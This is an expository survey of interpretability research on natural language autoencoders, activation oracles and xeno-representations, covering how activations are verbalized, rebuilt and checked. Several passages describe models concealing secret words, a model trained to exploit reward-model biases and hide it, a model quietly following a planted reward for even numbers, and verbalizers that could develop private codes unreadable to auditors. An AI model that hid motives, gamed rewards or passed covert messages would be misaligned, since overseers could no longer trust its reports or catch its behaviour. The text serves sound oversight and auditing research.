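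Concept Lens can find only phrases that a model can build from ordinary words. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, argue that models may also use distinctions for which people have no adequate concept. They call these xeno-representations. If $M$ is the set of distinctions a model represents and uses, and $H$ is the part of it that people can relate to their own concepts, the xeno-representations are the rest:

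$$X = M \setminus H.$$

Content that a model can't report isn't necessarily a xeno-representation. For example, the feature for the first digit of a page range lies outside the J-space, but a single phrase can explain it to a person. The large share of variance outside the J-space is therefore not evidence of xeno-representations.

Part of their argument relies on counting distinctions. A yes-or-no distinction divides the possible internal states into two groups, so three states allow eight distinctions and $N$ states allow $2^N$. With infinitely many states, some distinctions would have no finite description, but most of these would be arbitrary divisions that no model uses. On a real computer, $N$ is finite, which removes the obstacle, as it did for Cheng's continuous states. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge both points and treat whether trained models have xeno-representations as an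 empirical question.

They don't report finding one, and their examples are hypothetical. In one example, the same feature responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule. "Violated expectation" roughly covers all three, but the model might be tracking something more exact. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that researchers mostly find familiar concepts because their methods are designed to find them. The Jacobian lens has this bias too, since each of its directions is labelled with a token.

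One proposed standard for identifying a xeno-representation requires researchers to find the same internal structure in many contexts and show that altering it changes the model's behaviour in a specific way. Altering random directions by the same amount should not have that effect. Attempts to describe the structure in human terms must also repeatedly fail or produce conflicting descriptions.

This last condition is hard to satisfy, because people may not have thought of the right description. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that seemed to represent technical writing, because it responded to passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the expansion of the universe. The lens then gave "fake" and "fraud", and the passages turned out to include hoax and April Fools' papers. A more demanding test would be to ask people to predict, from the best available description,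 which new texts will activate the feature. The case for a xeno-representation becomes stronger if they fail with every description anyone can devise, while another model easily learns to make the same predictions.

Even if people can coin a word for any distinction they discover, a new name alone only specifies which structure is under study. Pierucci and colleagues call this designating a structure, and they separate it from interpreting what the structure represents. They name their own hypothetical examples, such as "syntactic braid" and "latent attractor", but those names don't supply an interpretation.

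A coined word can acquire meaning through use. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue, and an English speaker can learn them from examples. If people could learn to apply a coined word to new cases in the same way, the distinction it names would become a human concept. Coined words could therefore express distinctions that models use and people don't yet have, but there may also be distinctions that people could never learn. A word for one of those would be like the label on a warning light. An auditor could learn what a model tends to do when the light is on without understanding what triggered it.

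## Rebuilding an internal state from a written explanation

One way to measure how much of an activation a description preserves is to have a second model rebuild the activation from the description. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, do this as part of their training. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to restore it from the compressed version, which here is a few paragraphs of English. Researchers can score how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original even when nobody knows what the activation represents.

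### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

The verbalizer, which turns an activation into text, starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt asks for an explanation of a vector and contains a placeholder token. The researchers replace the placeholder's embedding with the activation, rescaled to a fixed length. In the open models, they made this length much greater than that of an ordinary embedding. They suspect that a long vector passes through the verbalizer's early layers almost unchanged until it reaches layers that can interpret it. The verbalizer then samples its description one token at a time at a temperature of 1, so the same activation can produce different descriptions.

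The reconstructor is another copy of the same model, cut off after the layer that the original activation came from. It reads the description inside a fixed prompt and takes its own activation at the last token. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this activation comes from reading the prompt and description, so it isn't the one the researchers want. The reconstructor therefore multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds a learned vector to get its guess at the original activation.

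The reconstructor sees neither the original activation nor the text that produced it. It knows a great deal about language and about activations in general, but anything it recovers about this particular activation must come from the description. If $h$ is the original activation and $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one, training tries to minimize the average squared distance between them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \operatorname{average} \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2.$$

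The researchers scale every activation to a length of 1 before they compare them.

### Learning to write from summaries

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because its inputs have never included a middle-layer activation in place of a word's embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut passages of text at random points and recorded the activation at the last token. Then they prompted Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features a language model would be using to predict what came next in each passage. One passage about Korean history was cut mid-name at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's summary described the text as a formal historical chronicle and included the need to complete the word "Joseon" before anything else could follow.

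The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage, the FVE was typically between 0.3 and 0.4.

Claude wrote the summaries from the text, without seeing any activations. The warm start therefore trains the verbalizer to imitate Claude's informed guesses about what the model is computing, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The verbalizer also keeps the format of the summaries through the rest of training. The prompt asked Claude to end each summary with an analysis of the last token, and finished verbalizers still end their descriptions that way.

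### Rewarding descriptions that rebuild the activation

In the next stage, which needs no summaries, the verbalizer writes a group of different descriptions for each activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from each description. Suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8). The reconstructor guesses (0.8, 0.6) from one description, for a squared error of 0.08, and (1, 0) from another, for an error of 0.80. The first description gets the higher reward, so the training step makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions like it. The same step also trains the reconstructor to guess more accurately from these descriptions.

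The reconstructor can learn by ordinary gradient descent, since a small change to its parameters changes its guess slightly. The verbalizer can't learn from the reconstruction error this way, because a small change to its parameters either leaves a chosen word the same or replaces it with a different one. It needs reinforcement learning, which samples several texts and makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

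Nothing in the reward requires readable English. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers produced garbled text even while the FVE rose. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues subtract a penalty from the reward. If $V$ is the current verbalizer, $V_0$ the version after the warm start and $r$ the reward, the verbalizer's goal is to maximize

$$\operatorname{average}(r) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(V \parallel V_0).$$

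The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is large when the verbalizer writes texts that its earlier version would have been very unlikely to write. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of this penalty, which keeps the text fairly fluent, although its quality still declines steadily during training. Part of the decline may come from using the negative logarithm of the error as the reward. In informal tests, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave clearer writing at the same FVE.

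### How much of the activation comes back

The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE between 0.6 and 0.8, with Opus 4.6 the lowest. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the FVE by about the same amount. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, a day and a half of reinforcement learning on 16 high-end graphics processors raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

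Other groups have obtained similar results with the published code. The Hugging Face model card for the released Qwen2.5-7B verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the training data. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and reached about 0.75. Another outside group reached 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B with a fifth as many documents.

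These scores are well above the 0.40 that an ideal code could achieve with 500 tokens of fluent English if every direction varied equally and independently, so real activations are evidently much easier to describe than activations of that kind. But an FVE of 0.71 still leaves 29% of the squared error, which means the rebuilt activation is typically about $\sqrt{0.29} \approx 0.54$ times as far from the original as the average activation is.

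A description can recover some of the variance by quoting the text, without any insight into what the model is doing. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that read only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. The full autoencoder, which received activations from 12 positions, reached about 0.8. The longest passage that autoencoder copied from the text averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the standard version.

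*Some observations about NLA explanations*, a LessWrong post, reports that descriptions of Gemma-3-12B's activations nearly always have three parts: the kind of document, a comment on a nearby sentence, and an analysis of the last token. Deleting the first two parts did little damage to the reconstruction, while deleting the third did much more. Activations were easy to rebuild at full words but hard to rebuild at spaces and punctuation marks. The post suggests that this is because a word like "rhythmic" reveals a lot about what the model is processing at that point, whereas a space could occur anywhere.

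The Claude verbalizers can't quote the whole text, because their descriptions are under 500 tokens and many of the activations came from longer texts. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some partial quotation and warn that more training could increase it.

### What the score leaves out

FVE can be high even when the reconstruction loses a direction that varies little but matters to the model's behaviour, as in the earlier example of a suspicion of being tested. Sensitivity to small differences is easiest to show at a model's last layer. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) finds that the directions the unembedding matrix amplifies least have an outsized effect on predictions. A change along one of them has little effect on the logits overall but can still change whether the model predicts "cup" or "glass". These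 aren't necessarily the directions with the least variance, and the autoencoders read an earlier layer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A more direct check is to put the rebuilt activation back into the model and see how well it predicts the next token. *SharedSAE* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, scores this as

$$\frac{\text{CE}_{\text{average}} - \text{CE}_{\text{rebuilt}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{average}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}},$$

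where CE is the model's prediction error with the average activation, the rebuilt one or the original in place. If these errors are 8, 3.5 and 2, the reconstruction has restored 75% of the lost performance. Two reconstructions with the same FVE could get very different scores on this test, since one might have lost only irrelevant detail and the other something the model needs.

Scaling activations to a length of 1 also discards information. The states (3, 1) and (6, 2) become identical, and a later layer that normalizes its input would compute the same output for both. But if the layer then adds that output, say (0, 2), to the original states, the results are (3, 3) and (6, 4), which point in different directions. The original length therefore affects how much later layers can change the state's direction, and the reconstructor does not recover it.

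Lek and colleagues identify a subtler gap, in which an informative description earns no extra reward. Suppose an activation of length 1 is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description is only "horizontal". This rules out half of the possibilities. But if the reconstructor guesses "right", its squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, for an average of 2. Without a description, any of the four guesses would also have an average squared error of 2. The reward doesn't increase because the average of the remaining possibilities is the same as before.

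Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from either "up" or "right", the description "horizontal" is enough to identify the original as "right", so that description now earns a reward.

Each autoencoder reads one layer at one token position, which for the web-spinning prompt in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral would be one of 374 vectors. The choice of layer can matter a great deal. In the mock audit of the Haiku 3.5 model with the hidden motive, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned the motive. Another, trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through, described individual habits but not the motive behind them.

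The token position being read can matter just as much. In a blackmail test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, but even descriptions of the activations right next to those words showed no sign of this suspicion. Reading every position could help, but it is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens because each position takes about 500 tokens of output.

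### Testing for a hidden code

The verbalizer and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code that a human reader would mistake for ordinary description. For instance, a list of five points can appear in 120 different orders, so its order can carry almost 7 bits without changing what the list means. The choice between "big" and "large" could carry one more bit.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such codes by changing the form of the descriptions while keeping their meaning. They shuffled the points, paraphrased the text or translated it into French, and gave the result to the reconstructor. If the order of the points or the exact wording had carried much of the information, the FVE would have dropped sharply. It fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with more training.

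Removing contradictions from the description, or shortening it to two or three sentences, did reduce the FVE substantially. Both changes also remove content, so we would expect a drop even without a code. The drop may have grown late in training, which would be worth watching, but this could simply be because later descriptions contain more content to lose.

These tests can detect a code that depends on the form of the text, but not one that depends on its meaning. If a verbalizer always wrote about Beethoven when the activation represented tennis, the reconstructor could learn the substitution. A French translation would still be about Beethoven, so the FVE would hardly change. The results are good evidence that the information is in the meaning of the descriptions, but the descriptions could still be false.

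### Editing a planned rhyme

A different kind of test is to change a description and observe the model's behaviour. If the reconstructor has learned how the model represents a rabbit, replacing "rabbit" in the description should change what the model does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They took the activation at the line break, before Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line. The verbalizer's description mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations and subtracted one from the other:

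$$\Delta = \hat{h}_{\text{edited}} - \hat{h}_{\text{original}}.$$

Errors that the two reconstructions share cancel out in this subtraction, which leaves mainly the effect of the edit. The researchers added the difference to the model's real activation at the line break, scaled to a chosen fraction $\alpha$ of that activation's length:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}.$$

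Once $\alpha$ was at least 0.5, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. One of the new lines was "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

This worked only about half the time. Some of the other lines were barely coherent, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. The edited description also contained the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply have made the model more likely to output that word, regardless of what it had planned.

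### Replacing the activation outright

Steering adds to the original activation, so anything the description left out is still there. Patching is a stricter test because it replaces the original with the edited reconstruction. On Opus 4.6, patching had no effect on the model's behaviour.

There are several possible reasons. The reconstruction may have been too inaccurate for the model to use, or the plan may have been stored at several positions or at another layer. The patch changes one layer at the line break, so later tokens can still attend to the unaltered activations at earlier layers and positions. The model could also work out the rhyme again from "grab it" when it reaches the end of the second line.

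On Haiku 3.5, by contrast, patching consistently produced "mouse". The autoencoder for that model was trained at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had previously located the rhyme plan. This suggests that a written description can sometimes replace the whole activation, at least for one planned word. The failure on Opus 4.6 shows that a description can identify the right plan without giving researchers control over it.

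### Changing "rewarded" to "penalized"

In another experiment, the edited text did not contain the expected answer. The user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model always gave an odd number when that line was absent, but when it was present the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

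The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned that even numbers were rewarded. The researchers edited these passages to describe even numbers as penalized, and turned the edit into a steering vector as before. They averaged the vector over five different descriptions of the same activation and added it at a single token, the bracket that closed the line of code. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

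This is better evidence than the rhyme, because the edit concerned a reason for the answer rather than the answer itself. But a random vector is a weak control, because almost any sensible edit might disrupt the model's use of the reward more than random noise would. Edits to unrelated parts of the description would have been a stronger control. The behaviour also depended on the size of the reward and on the sampling settings, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

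### Reading more layers and positions

Bazzani and Mossing tried to get around the limit of one layer and one position. Some of their tests used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. On six of these models, a standard autoencoder found the word more reliably from an early layer's activation than from layer 24's, even though it had trained only on layer 24.

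They therefore built a verbalizer that receives 28 layers at once. A second version also receives a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions, with learned weights. The first was better at finding secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected at layer 12. The second was also better at working out from an excerpt when a book was written. In both versions the reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, because rebuilding more layers brought no clear benefit. The verbalizer is therefore rewarded for including information from other layers only if it helps to rebuild layer 24.

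To cover long transcripts with less compute, they also averaged the activations over a stretch of text and described the average. Whether this helps depends on how widely the information is spread across the activations. Signs of the secret word were concentrated at the start of the model's turn, so averaging diluted them. When the model had made up a fact, nearly every activation in the invented passage carried some sign of the fabrication, and averaging over the passage made these signs easier to find.

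In several tests the descriptions contained information that Qwen3-8B couldn't reliably give when asked. For essays by writers from nine native-language groups, it usually identified the writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays themselves. The same was true for the age of bloggers and the period of books. The larger Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the advantage of using descriptions may disappear for more capable models.

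Scores on all the tests in the comparison improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became less likely to reveal the period of a book or a plausible method for solving a maths problem, although the reconstruction reward kept rising. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that further training may replace details that matter to an auditor with ones that are more useful for rebuilding the vector. The reconstruction score is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training.

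### Adding and subtracting activations

A verbalizer trains on activations that come from real text. It could in principle treat each as an unrelated item to look up, in which case it would fail on new combinations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with word analogies. Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq, so if the model's activations capture the relationship,

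$$h(\text{Greece}) - h(\text{Athens}) + h(\text{Baghdad})$$

should be close to the activation for Iraq. The researchers made about 30,000 such combinations and gave them to the verbalizers that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had released for four open models.

The target word, here "Iraq", appeared in 80% to 87% of the descriptions, and the subtracted word almost never appeared. In cases where descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the target, it still appeared in 77% to 82% of descriptions of the combination. This helps rule out simple association, since a third word like "Baghdad" might bring Iraq to mind without any arithmetic.

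These figures are for activations at the word itself. In three of the four models, mentions of the target at some later positions were rare or partly depended on the third word. The test also covers only simple relationships between single words. Still, it shows that the verbalizers can describe vectors that probably no prompt would produce, and that the descriptions change sensibly when the vectors do.

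### Using the same autoencoder on a changed model

Developers fine-tune their models repeatedly, and training a new autoencoder for every version would be expensive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that autoencoders transfer well between versions but didn't study this carefully. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured transfer on 20 secret-word versions of each of their four models. The table shows the average change in FVE from the original model to its fine-tuned versions, and how far fine-tuning moved the activations. A distance of 1 is about as far as ordinary activations typically vary.

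| Model | Shift, secret-word prompts | FVE change, secret-word prompts | Shift, neutral prompts | FVE change, neutral prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | +0.10 | 0.09 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.26 | −0.02 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.52 | −0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.72 | −0.31 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

The scores of the Qwen and Gemma autoencoders fell only a little. The Llama autoencoder's score fell much more, but it started higher and ended about level with the Qwen autoencoder's score on its original model. The size of the shift explains only part of the difference, since Gemma-3-27B also shifted a lot and its autoencoder's score fell little.

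The FVE may have improved without the descriptions getting better. The researchers divided every error by the variance of the original model's activations, so if fine-tuning made the activations more alike, they would be easier to guess and the FVE would rise.

The original autoencoder was unusable on a more heavily retrained model, Qwen2.5-Coder, which shares its origins with Qwen2.5-7B but was trained further on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. An auditor can check in advance whether an autoencoder is still usable by measuring how far the activations have moved, or by running the reconstructor and looking at the FVE.

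A high fraction of variance explained on a fine-tuned model doesn't guarantee that the descriptions will mention what changed. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 models that had each learned to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". The descriptions named the secret word at only 14% to 27% of positions, so an auditor would need to read descriptions from several positions.

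Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's and had the verbalizer describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models, often at positions before the user's prompt began, so an auditor could find it without knowing what to ask. Some matches were weak evidence, because the verbalizers mentioned "book" for nearly every model, whatever its secret. Training the verbalizers further on such differences raised the share of descriptions that named the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% on new Qwen models, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% on Gemma-3-12B.

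The method did less well when the change was a broad tendency. An AI agent used the descriptions to work out what the training had been about for three Qwen models fine-tuned to give harmful advice. Its answers averaged 2.67 out of 5, compared with 1.80 for an agent that could only talk to the models and 3.55 for one that used an older technique for comparing activations. The descriptions tended to open with the style and format of the text, which drew attention away from brief mentions of the advice.

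Unrelated models may even be able to share a verbalizer. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* took feature directions that a sparse autoencoder had found in Qwen2.5, mapped them linearly into Gemma-3's activation space, and had a Gemma verbalizer describe them. The descriptions reliably matched the meaning of the original features, although the test covered single features, not complete activations.

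## Whether an explanation that rebuilds the state also describes it

A reconstructor can rebuild an activation only if the description it reads contains information about that activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld argue that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activation. The description can still be wrong about what the activation does in the model.

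A description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and is "the model deciding to soften bad news". The first part identifies the activation, and the second characterizes it by giving it a role. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation equally well from the first part alone, deleting the role would not change the score. Replacing it with a false role, such as estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new wording moved the rebuilt vector, and the score could even go up.

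The Dallas experiment directly tested whether the internal pattern for Texas played a part in the model's answer, and swapping out the pattern changed the answer. Šekrst and Geld contrast this test with two descriptions of the same pattern, "the state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State". A reconstructor that recovered only the idea of Texas would score the two descriptions equally, although only the first suggests how the model got from Dallas to Austin.

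Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in a description produced a vector that changed Claude's choice of numbers, which could be taken to show that characterizing words matter. Šekrst and Geld accept the result but point out that the evidence came from steering the model and watching its behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. They also think the result leaves open whether the altered state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers.

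They propose using the same procedure as a routine check. An auditor would edit the claim about the activation's role and see whether the rebuilt vector changes. If it doesn't, the score gives the claim no support. If it does, the auditor can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. They would also like verbalizers to list identifying and characterizing claims separately. This could be awkward, because in a phrase like "a plan to end the line with 'rabbit'", "rabbit" identifies the activation and "plan" characterizes it.

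### Telling a true account from a false one

An auditor often has to choose between two plausible accounts, for example that a user wants help with a trademark or with a copyright. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, points out that the verbalizer is never trained to make this choice. Training compares each rebuilt activation with the original, without testing whether the description rules out a rival account.

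A short proof shows that no reconstruction score can guarantee a readable description. Let $V$ be the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, and let $\sigma$ be any one-to-one rule for rewriting texts, such as swapping "trademark" and "copyright" wherever they occur. Suppose the verbalizer applies this rule to everything it writes, and the reconstructor reverses it before reading. Then

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V,$$

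so every activation comes back exactly as before, while a person reading the descriptions gets the wrong word every time. The proof doesn't show that real verbalizers do this, and their warm start on ordinary summaries makes a wholesale swap unlikely. How well people or other models can use the descriptions therefore has to be measured separately.

To measure it, Denamganaï used 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote short true accounts of aspects such as its topic, and up to eight altered versions of each account with one or two claims changed. One altered version changed a "reality-shifting" adventure to a "time-traveling" one. A second language model, the judge, read the verbalizer's description of an activation near the end of the conversation and picked the account that best fit the description.

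True accounts can stand out from their rivals even without the description, so Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from the wrong conversations. If $A$ is the judge's score with the right description and $A_0$ its score with the wrong one, the gain is

$$\frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

A gain of 0% means the description didn't help, and 100% means it led to a perfect score. For Qwen, $A$ was 0.615 and $A_0$ was 0.563, which gives a gain of 12%. For Gemma, the gain was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was between 92% and 100%.

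The results were much better when the rivals were true accounts of other conversations. Most of the methods that read Qwen's descriptions or activations then gained between 58% and 74%. Denamganaï also cites Chalnev, who independently invented a similar autoencoder and could use a description to find the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. The descriptions are thus useful for identifying which text an activation came from, but poor for determining exactly what the text contained.

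Some of this loss may occur because a single activation near the end of a conversation doesn't hold every detail in an easily readable form, rather than because of the verbalizer. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, gained only 17% on the same task when applied directly to Qwen's activations.

One test deals with this problem by having models answer multiple-choice questions, sometimes after a hint such as a professor's opinion. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had caused its choice. In the control cases, the hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of transcript look alike, so only a second run without the hint shows whether the hint caused the answer.

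On general-knowledge questions, a linear probe on the activation just before the answer ranked a random hint-driven case above a random control 73% of the time for Qwen and 87% for Gemma, so the activations contained some information about whether the hint had mattered. But none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and no method that used them gained more than 8%. Denamganaï read the descriptions at only one position, so the verbalizers might have mentioned the hint elsewhere.

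Bazzani and Mossing ran a similar test on Qwen3-8B, and scores stopped improving after 100 rounds of training. They suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done under other circumstances. Denamganaï's probe results are evidence against this as a general explanation, although the models and hints differed.

### Which claims are usually right

Anyone with the original text can check what a description claims about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 do this for descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations. Claims about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, compared with 28% for claims about named people, places or works and 24% for specific details such as quotations. Most false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the verbalizer named a particular set of royal annals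 that the passage didn't mention.

The researchers also found that true claims were more likely than false ones to appear in several of the descriptions of a text's last few tokens. An auditor can use this repetition as a rough filter, but the repeated claims are not independent evidence. Neighbouring activations contain much of the same information, and the same verbalizer may make the same error on all of them.

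If the reconstructor relies more on true claims than on false ones, deleting a true claim should worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found this on average. They also found that deleting a false but related claim worsened it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results for individual texts were so noisy that the researchers call the reconstructor only a weak check on any single claim.

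Šekrst and Geld think the same results support their argument. A claim about the wrong Korean king puts the reconstructor closer to the right activation than a claim about baseball does, so it scores higher even though both are false. The test also covered only claims about the text, not claims about what the model was doing with it. If reconstruction strongly rewarded truth, false claims should have become rarer during training, but their rate stayed roughly flat.

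Denamganaï described an experiment in which the experimenters had Claude write deliberately false summaries and used them for the warm start of an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The autoencoder reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one trained on ordinary summaries. A judge model rated 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the ordinary autoencoder. The ordinary autoencoder's figure had been 21% after the warm start, before reinforcement learning lowered it.

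The false summaries still had some use, because Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Descriptions of the last token matter most for reconstruction, so a few accurate words may have been enough. The experimenters also ended every ordinary summary with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage. Training removed that sentence within 100 rounds, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstructor. It seems that training removes useless text quite efficiently, but that false text can survive if it helps rebuild the activation.

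Developers can reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing trained their verbalizers for 50 extra rounds in which a judge model rewarded verifiably true claims and penalized verifiably false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, with little harm to most other abilities, though they became less likely to reveal concepts the researchers had injected. When the researchers applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. The judge can only check claims against the text, so this training may not make claims about the model's plans or suspicions more accurate.

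### Reading the activation or guessing from the text

A true description may still contain only what an auditor could have learned by reading the prompt. Information about a model is privileged if it is available from the model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two older methods could provide privileged information. Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt and lets an untrained model complete it. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations.

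Earlier studies had tested these methods on simple facts, such as the currency of a country named in the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, LIT got 64% of the answers right on average and Patchscopes 38%. The same model also got 64% when given the text and the question instead of activations. An 8-billion-parameter Ministral model got 68% from the text, more than it did with either method.

Li and colleagues then trained a model to recover the text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the recovered text. This also gave about 64%, averaged over the six kinds of fact. So LIT's success on these questions doesn't show that it learned anything about the model beyond what the model had read.

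In a stricter test, the researchers taught Llama facts about invented people, such as their countries and favourite foods, and asked the verbalizers about them. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the facts fitted the stereotypes associated with the names. This fell to 3% when they shuffled the facts among the names, and to zero when they invented the countries and foods as well as the people. In the shuffled version, the verbalizer's answers agreed more with the original stereotypes than with what Llama had learned.

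They also ran the reverse experiment, teaching the made-up facts to the verbalizer but not to the model it was reading. LIT still gave the answer it had been taught between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the kind of fact. The verbalizer had apparently identified the name from the activation and supplied the fact from its own training. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each kind of fact had at most ten options.

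The score of zero on made-up facts is weaker evidence, because a verbalizer can hardly name a country it has never encountered. It is also unclear how well the activations encoded these facts. In a related test, a linear probe got only 18% to 38% right, no better overall than verbalizers that had also learned the facts.

In *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, Jakkli and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection to activation oracles. These more recent models are trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and much of their training consists of predicting the words near an activation. An oracle can therefore answer many questions by inferring the nearby text and paraphrasing it, which Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. It can fill in the rest from its own general knowledge.

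*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) reports that about half of the free-text answers in the study were too generic to check. More specific answers were often wrong. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a forum post about the same work, describes an oracle that wrote about the letters in "BANANA" while the model was solving a problem about arranging plates in a circle. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training in four ways, which made the oracles much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

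If the descriptions came only from text inversion, two models that read the same text should get the same description. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tested this with the models that hide "moon", "ship" or "snow", using identical user messages that contained none of these words. At positions in these messages, the descriptions named the model's own secret word 12% to 25% of the time, and another model's word at most 2.8% of the time.

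The verbalizers had trained only on the original models, which had no secret, so they couldn't have learned the secret word in training. The difference must have come from the activations. This is strong evidence that a verbalizer can convey privileged information. But naming "moon" only identifies something in the activation, and an auditor would still need to find out that the model was concealing it.

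*Activation Oracles* reports that its oracles also sometimes recovered harmful tendencies and facts about people that a model had acquired through fine-tuning, although neither appeared in the text. This suggests that not every method shares the failures of LIT and Patchscopes.

In Bazzani and Mossing's tests on Qwen3-8B, the descriptions helped the model identify a writer's age, period or native language more accurately than the text itself did, so they probably did more than paraphrase the text. But the information wasn't strictly privileged, since Claude Opus 4.8 did even better from the text alone. The question isn't settled for verbalizers in general, and *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) still called it contested in November.

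### Finding a planted motive

The mock audit of Claude Haiku 3.5 is a more practical test, because the researchers knew the motive they had planted. They had trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and to hide this. To succeed, an auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these biases.

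Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a typical success. The auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and had the verbalizer describe activations throughout the answer. The verbalizer sometimes described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. Features from a sparse autoencoder could reveal a tendency to put chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected this tendency to the other habits.

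When auditors could search only the documents from the first stage of training, the descriptions brought no benefit, because auditors found the fictional study almost at once without them. The descriptions also didn't help auditors find many more of the individual habits. They mainly helped auditors see what the habits had in common.

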